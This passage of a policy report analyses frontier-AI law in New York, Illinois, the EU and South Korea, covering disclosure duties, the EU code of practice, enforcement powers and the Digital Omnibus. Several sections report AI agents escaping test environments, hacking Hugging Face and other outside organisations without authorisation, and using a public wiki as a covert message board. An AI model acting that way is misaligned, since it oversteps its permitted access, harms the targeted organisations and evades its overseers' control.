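A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay a share of the office's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the office publishes a list of developers that have filed. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenue of more than $500 million.

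The office's power to make rules could matter more than any of these duties. It may adopt regulations to carry out the act and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's agency has no comparable general power. When the attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's definitions, OpenAI had to ask the California legislature for a change. New York's office could try to require reports of similar events by regulation, although a developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

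New York's act is weaker in a few respects. It has no whistleblower protections specific to AI, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Setting up the regulator

Hochul announced the plan for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in early 2026 (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). The office did not get its first full-time employee until September, when Hochul named Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

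On 10 November the state opened an online portal where large developers can register, according to a governor's press release, SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). They have until 1 January 2027 to register. The release also announced a Binghamton University research centre with more than 80 researchers, which will independently test advanced AI systems. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models.

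Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement, under Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division. The unit will also handle privacy, online scams and the state's chatbot laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The act did not require New York to create the unit, and the state has done so before the law takes effect. The unit will have few staff to check reports from some of the world's richest companies.

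### A common standard or a bill cut down by lobbying?

On one reading, New York extended a common standard and made it slightly stricter. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that New York and California were setting de facto national rules while Congress failed to agree on any. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the law as a victory over millions of dollars in lobbying.

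The other reading is that lobbying weakened a strong bill to match California's law. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter, had already opposed the early draft as an obstacle to innovation. After the June vote, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hochul to veto the bill (Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states*). Hochul proposed scaling it back after industry lobbying, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). On the day she signed the bill, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California's law and thanked her.

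The final act is a tightening because New York had no law on frontier models before, but it is clearly weaker than the June bill. Hochul's complaint about vague drafting could explain why the ban was dropped, since the bill never said what made a risk "unreasonable". The wish to match California could explain the new definitions and the revenue test. But neither reason required New York to cut the fines by 90% or delay the start until 2027. Industry pressure better explains those changes.

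There is less evidence that rivalry with China shaped the amendments. The objection quoted from Hochul's memo concerns drafting, and Tech:NYC's statement concerns the cost of following different rules in different states. The White House did invoke the rivalry in September 2026, when an official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine America's "ability to lead in the global AI race". The amendments had been law for six months by then, and New York kept preparing to enforce them despite the official's objection.

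### Illinois and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law follows the California and New York model but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no state had required before (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Its maximum fines match New York's. Illinois adopted a safeguard that legislators in both California and New York had dropped, which is evidence that California's law had not become an upper limit for other states.

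Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, a successor to New York's law, at the end of October 2026. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing their models, so it would again include well-funded companies with little revenue. State-licensed examiners would check developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training or automated AI research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

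This is still a proposal, and it goes well beyond what the legislature passed in 2025. Gounardes defended it by saying, "It's time to rein in the AI arms race" (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). He treats the race as a reason to regulate, although supporters of lighter rules usually cite it to argue for less regulation.

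## What must developers of general-purpose models do under EU law?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one accepted way to meet them.

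The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. By early December it had demanded information from more than 30 developers, and had separately questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their test environments. It had not announced any fines or ordered any model off the market.

The EU adopted the act in June 2024, before the US government turned against AI safety rules, but it still had to decide whether to let the duties start on time. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed other parts of the act but left enforcement against model developers on schedule (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

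### The binding duties

Article 53 of the act requires developers of general-purpose models of every size to keep technical information ready for the authorities and for companies that build products on their models. Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk, the act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents,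 and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer therefore can't avoid the act by moving from Paris to San Francisco if it still wants European customers. This removes one of the conditions for a regulatory race. A developer could still keep its best models out of Europe, and fear of that could make European governments more cautious about regulating.

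### A lower threshold than California's

The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26, ten times as high. If ten thousand chips would take 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, they would pass the EU's threshold in about 12.

The first model from Norvane, the fictional developer, fell just outside California's law but used nine times the EU's threshold for training compute. The EU also has no revenue test, so a company with a powerful model and almost no sales has all the same duties. However, the code of practice allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways.

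Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter thought the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests based on capabilities or make the presumption easier to contest.

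### From risk assessment to release

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed it and still broken the act.

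Suppose that Norvane signs the code and wants to release a new model in Europe. It first needs what the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which California's law does not require. In it, Norvane has to define tiers of risk, say which tiers it considers acceptable and why, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. Norvane must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the release and, within five business days of finalizing it, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

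Norvane must then identify the model's systemic risks. It must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determine which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

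The analysis of each risk has five parts:

- Norvane gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research literature, records of past incidents and forecasts.
- It evaluates the model, for example by testing how well it can find and exploit software flaws.
- It models how the risk could lead to harm.
- It estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
- It keeps monitoring the model after release.

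Norvane next compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risks are acceptable. Under the code, that decision determines whether the company may go on developing, releasing or using the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). If the tests show that the model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, Norvane has to add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before releasing the model, even if it publishes the result.

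This comes close to the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York dropped from the RAISE Act. The main weakness is that Norvane defines acceptable risk itself. The AI Office can read and challenge its reasons, but the code sets no limit that every developer must respect.

Safeguards have to work throughout the model's life, including during development and internal use. They might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who can use it. A separate security commitment in the code requires Norvane to protect the model, and the buildings and computers that hold it, so that nobody can steal or release the weights (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

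Norvane must also prepare a model report for the AI Office that describes the model, the evaluations and safeguards, and the reasons for judging the risks acceptable. The public gets at most a summary. California's law instead requires a large developer to publish its report on a released model, and the state does not receive a fuller version.

Qualified outside evaluators must also assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has shown that the model is about as safe as a comparable one, or it could not find suitable evaluators despite reasonable efforts. Norvane must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its chains of thought (the steps it writes out before answering) and a version with as few safeguards as possible. That version helps evaluators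 measure what the model could do if someone got around its protections.

The code goes further than California's law on external evaluation, but its exceptions are open to dispute. It also does not specify how much access is adequate or how long a proper evaluation takes. The AI Office held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and published the results as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

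### Reporting incidents

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
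| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter for most incidents that both laws cover, but the code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident even if nobody is hurt. This made a difference after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, while California's authorities did not consider it reportable, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

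OpenAI filed another report after its agents used DseWiki, a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when it arrived. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI also waited weeks to file the report, it may have missed the legal deadline, but the Commission has not accused it of that.

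### What changed between the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final code. By the third, in March 2025, they had dropped the performance indicators meant to measure how well companies kept their commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments on systemic risk. The final code has ten, mainly because the experts merged several. For example, outside evaluation no longer has its own commitment and is instead covered in an appendix, which signatories still have to follow.

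The final code weakened whistleblower protection more. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks, but the final code covers the subject within a broader measure on a "healthy risk culture". In their statement, the experts listed whistleblower protection among the gaps that EU law still had to fill and asked the AI Office for a dedicated reporting channel, which it has since opened.

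The rules on fundamental rights became stricter. The third draft let developers choose whether to consider risks to these rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, and the final text requires developers to consider these risks when listing possible risks, though they are still not among the four that are compulsory.

The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to argue against the draft code of practice. After the Commission confirmed the final version, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

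It is hard to tell which changes the pressure caused. The experts said only that they had taken in comments from developers, civil society and other specialists, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. American objections did not stop the code or delay the duties behind it. They may have softened its wording, but the changes between drafts do not establish that.

### Who signed and who refused

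Most of the leading Western developers have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The Commission's April version of the list had 28 names. By September eight had gone and one had been added. None of the eight was a leading developer, so the shorter list is weak evidence of any change in support among leading developers.

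Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The technology news site TechInformed also quoted the company's complaint that the code set Europe "down the wrong path". Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the heaviest safety duties, and rejected the code's other two chapters. It said that it supported AI safety (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)) but criticised other parts of the code as harmful to innovation and the copyright rules as overreach. Its position had not changed by September 2026. This choice fits poorly with the idea that developers most want to escape safety duties.

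No Chinese developer was on the list in 2025 or in September 2026. Chinese developers that offer models in the EU have the same legal duties as other developers.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has all the same duties under the AI Act. It has to show in another way that it complies, for example with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it does. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

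Signing the code therefore makes a company's relationship with its regulator more predictable. Signatories can still withdraw at any time, and if the Commission updates the code, companies can decide whether to sign the new version.

### A year without enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office could not compel developers to do anything. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on a panel of independent scientists, who would alert it to dangerous models. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, about two months before its full powers began. For most of that year, compliance depended on companies' goodwill and their fear of what the Commission might do later.

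Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give them access.
- It can order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
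- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Norvane, with annual revenue of $800 million, could face a fine of up to $24 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

On 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how the European Commission will use these powers. The Commission may ask for the model weights, the source code and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot see how the Commission tests the model. Outside experts must be independent of the developer, and the Commission looks at their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

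In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this if the model threatens serious damage to health or safety and there is initial evidence of a breach. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Neither California nor New York gives its AI regulator comparable powers to inspect a model or stop its release.

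How well these powers work depends on the people who use them. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who drafted the code had asked for 100 in the safety unit and 200 in total. The AI Office can also draw on the 60-member scientific panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

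Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the law. This covers the models the experts named as typical cases when the code came out, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models, including those that caused the most concern in 2026, get no such delay.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

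Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protecting models from theft by humans or AI, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use released models. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

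Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies outside that informal exchange. Wilson Sonsini noted that the AI Office also prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. This approach probably gets information faster when a company cooperates, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator is getting results or just waiting.

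The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents with OpenAI's agents became known. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The investigation covered the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

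The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies to report every case in which a model had escaped containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. Members of the scientific panel had contributed questions.

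Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (SpringLex, 2024). Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that this exemption puts internal testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the most dangerous behaviour of 2026 occurred.

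There are good arguments on the other side. The exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, so it would not protect a company testing a model it already sold. A developer that later releases the tested model must also show that it assessed the risks properly, and an escape during testing is plainly relevant to that. The code, which both companies signed, covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the act, so it would not settle the matter in court.

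OpenAI notified the EU, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the exemption, although the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)). By early December the Commission had not announced preliminary findings against either company, so no court had had reason to decide who was right.

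## What did the EU postpone, and what did it add?

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act for the first time. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, the act's term for AI used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or medical devices. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office more power. The EU justified the delay mainly by pointing to late technical standards, but it also said it wanted to make European business more competitive.

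### From proposal to law

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Negotiators had little time because the first high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. They expected a deal in late April but disagreed about products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 7 May (White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the 2 August deadline and three days after publication (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

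Postponing the high-risk rules loosened EU regulation, even though no company had yet had to follow them. The duties and their starting date were already law, and many companies would have had to comply within a week.

### The new dates

The EU gave companies that sell software for ranking job applicants 16 more months to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, moving the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date also applies to the other listed areas, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, migration and border control. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, the EU moved the deadline by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

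The Commission had wanted the rules to start applying once standards were available, and by these two dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made the two dates the fixed start dates instead. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the rules will now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

A third, short delay applied to the rule that providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems launched since 2 August 2026 have had to comply from the start, while older systems had until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed giving older systems until 2 February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

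### Grok and the new bans

The Commission's November proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. Within weeks, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the resulting images spread across the platform. The Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened investigations into AI-generated sexual images. The Council then added a ban to its negotiating position (Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update*). Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, also pushed for a ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

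The timing and wording of the EU's ban suggest that Grok influenced it, although the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not name Grok. The text refers to the spread of "nudification" apps, which existed long before the scandal. But the ban also covers general-purpose chatbots like Grok, which a ban only on apps built to undress people would have missed.

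Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, sells an image generator for advertising. Norvane breaks the ban if users can predictably and repeatedly get the generator to produce realistic nude images of identifiable people without those people's explicit consent, and Norvane lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Filters, refusal training and limits on use can count as safeguards. Norvane does not break the ban merely because its model can make such images. A person or company using the generator breaks the ban only by using it to make them. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for activities such as police work and safety testing.

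Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), compared with 3% for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. The bans tighten the rules for developers of leading models as well as operators of obscure websites.

Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the bans took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites received more than six million visits from the EU in October. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they stop such tools from spreading. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed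 limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the regulators, though the companies had seven months' notice after the May deal.

### More power for the AI Office

The AI Office already supervised general-purpose models, and the omnibus put it in charge of many of the products built on them. It is now solely responsible when the same company or group makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and much of finance.

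For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to give access to its AI. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

Part of this is a transfer of power rather than an increase, because national authorities would otherwise have done the work. A single regulator can still be stricter in practice if it has more expertise and is harder to play off against others. It could also become a bottleneck. The Commission's proposal estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, and that it could reassign only 15 from other work.

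### One law, several directions

| Part of the AI Act | Direction | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | Kept | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as planned |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Kept | Began on 2 August 2026, as planned |
| Registering systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers low-risk | Kept | Providers submit less information |
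| High-risk systems in listed areas | Delayed | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Delayed | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output | Delayed | Four extra months for systems already on the market |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Cut | Companies must support training but need not ensure a sufficient level of knowledge |
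| AI in machinery | Cut | Most of the act no longer applies directly; machinery law must include equivalent rules by 2 August 2028 |
| Definition of a safety component | Cut | Excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Duties of mid-sized companies | Cut | Simpler documentation and lower maximum fines |
| Banned practices | Strengthened | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
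| Powers of the AI Office | Strengthened | Supervises more systems and can inspect companies |

The relief for mid-sized companies applies to those with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The cut for machinery may be small, since the Commission must write requirements into machinery law that give consistent protection. The omnibus also requires the Commission to identify where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that companies can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

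Parliament and the Council rejected some of the deeper cuts the Commission had proposed. The Commission wanted to abolish the registration duty for systems providers consider low-risk, but the EU's data protection authorities objected. The Commission also wanted to shift the whole duty to promote knowledge of AI from companies to governments. On both points, the final law is stricter than the proposal but weaker than the original act.

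### Late standards or fear of falling behind?

Harmonised standards are detailed technical specifications. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, so it doesn't have to work out what "robust" means for a hiring tool. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

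The omnibus passage that justifies the new dates gives these reasons and warns of higher costs for companies, but it does not mention competitiveness. The standards were indeed missing, and the delay mostly affected the rules that depended on them. But companies can comply with the act without standards, even if it costs more and leaves them less certain that they have done enough. The missing standards also do not explain why the EU weakened the duty to train staff.

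Competitiveness is more prominent elsewhere. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) begins with the aim of strengthening competitiveness and reducing regulatory burden. After the final vote, the Council called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*).

This language follows the Draghi report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in 2024. Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology, partly because of heavy regulation, including the AI Act. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, and the Commission refused. Draghi called for a pause in September,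 and the Commission proposed a delay in November.

The evidence that the US government caused the delay is weaker. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had been discussing changes to the act with the Trump administration. However, the US mission's earlier objections concerned the code of practice, and the omnibus did not delay the legal duties underlying that code. The delay helped many European companies, and banks welcomed it (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). If the EU had acted mainly to please Washington, it would more likely have postponed the rules for OpenAI and Google.

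The most plausible explanation for the delay is that the standards were late and concern about competitiveness made the EU unwilling to apply the high-risk rules without them. This supports the claim that rules would be stricter without competition between states. The evidence is better than for the amendments in California or New York, because EU institutions themselves cited competitiveness as a reason. It isn't conclusive, since "competitiveness" can also mean lower costs for companies that have no foreign rival.

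The Commission expected the whole proposal to save €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 per EU resident. It did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. Without one, it is hard to check whether a shorter delay would have been enough.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU also abandoned the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022 to help people who sue for compensation when AI harms them. Victims often can't see how a system reached its decision, which makes it hard to prove that someone's negligence caused the harm. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

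The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the Council. The Commission prepares its annual work programme over months, so JD Vance's Paris speech cannot have caused the decision, although the announcement came in the same week and looked like a concession. The wider push for simpler rules is a more likely influence.

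The withdrawal loosened the rules only compared with what the EU had planned, because the directive never became law. The EU also adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The new directive makes it easier to claim compensation for injuries and property damage caused by defective software, including AI. It would not help someone who lost a job opportunity because a hiring tool discriminated against them, though the abandoned directive might have.

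### Will the delay become a repeal?

Critics of the delay fear that the high-risk rules will never fully apply. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act (Uuk 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

For some systems, the delay has the same effect as a repeal. The act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Moving the start to December 2027 extends this exemption to high-risk systems launched in the extra 16 months. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many AI products change often, so the exemption may matter less for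 them than for machines with a fixed design.

The Commission answers that it changed the timetable but kept the level of protection. Its *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* said that the new schedule would help ensure that standards were in place before the rules began. The central requirements for high-risk systems survived. Even Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only bought time. But a job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

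The fixed dates make another delay harder, because Parliament and the Council would have to pass another law. They have already done so once, days before a deadline. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. If most are still missing in late 2027, companies can argue for another delay on the same grounds that succeeded in 2026.

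## How strict is Korea's AI Basic Act?

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a binding law on AI in general, but its penalties are small and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,400. Since 22 January 2026, the act has required safety measures for the most powerful models, precautions for AI used in sensitive areas such as medicine and lending, and labels on AI-generated content. When the act took effect, the requirements for powerful models and sensitive uses applied to very few companies, if any.

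Korea is a hard case for the claim that geopolitical competition loosens AI safety rules everywhere, because it openly competes in AI. The government's action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. It cites American and Chinese AI plans as background and lists regulatory reform among its twelve fields of work.

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the act and passed it on 26 December 2024 with support from both main parties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Over the next year, the US government turned against AI safety rules, and the EU proposed delaying some of its own. A Canadian bill from which Korea had taken the term "high-impact AI" lapsed in January 2025. Korea kept to its schedule, and *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes its act as the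 first general AI law in the world to apply in full.

The act is also meant to help Korea compete. The purposes in its first article include protecting human rights and dignity and "strengthening national competitiveness", as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's official list of articles (2026), 17 articles cover support for AI technology and industry, and 10 cover ethics and trust.

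### Safety measures for the most powerful models

Article 32 requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor for safety incidents. They must also send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which is in charge of the act. The ministry's draft safety notice gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts. That is about half the time California allows but more than New York's 72 hours.

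The act leaves the details to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a vote in parliament. Under the decree, a model has to meet all three of these conditions, as the law firm ZwillGen explains:

- Its training compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

California's law covers any model that crosses almost the same compute threshold as Korea's, but the Korean ministry must also judge how advanced and how dangerous a model is. This extra condition may let a model drop out of the category once newer ones overtake it.

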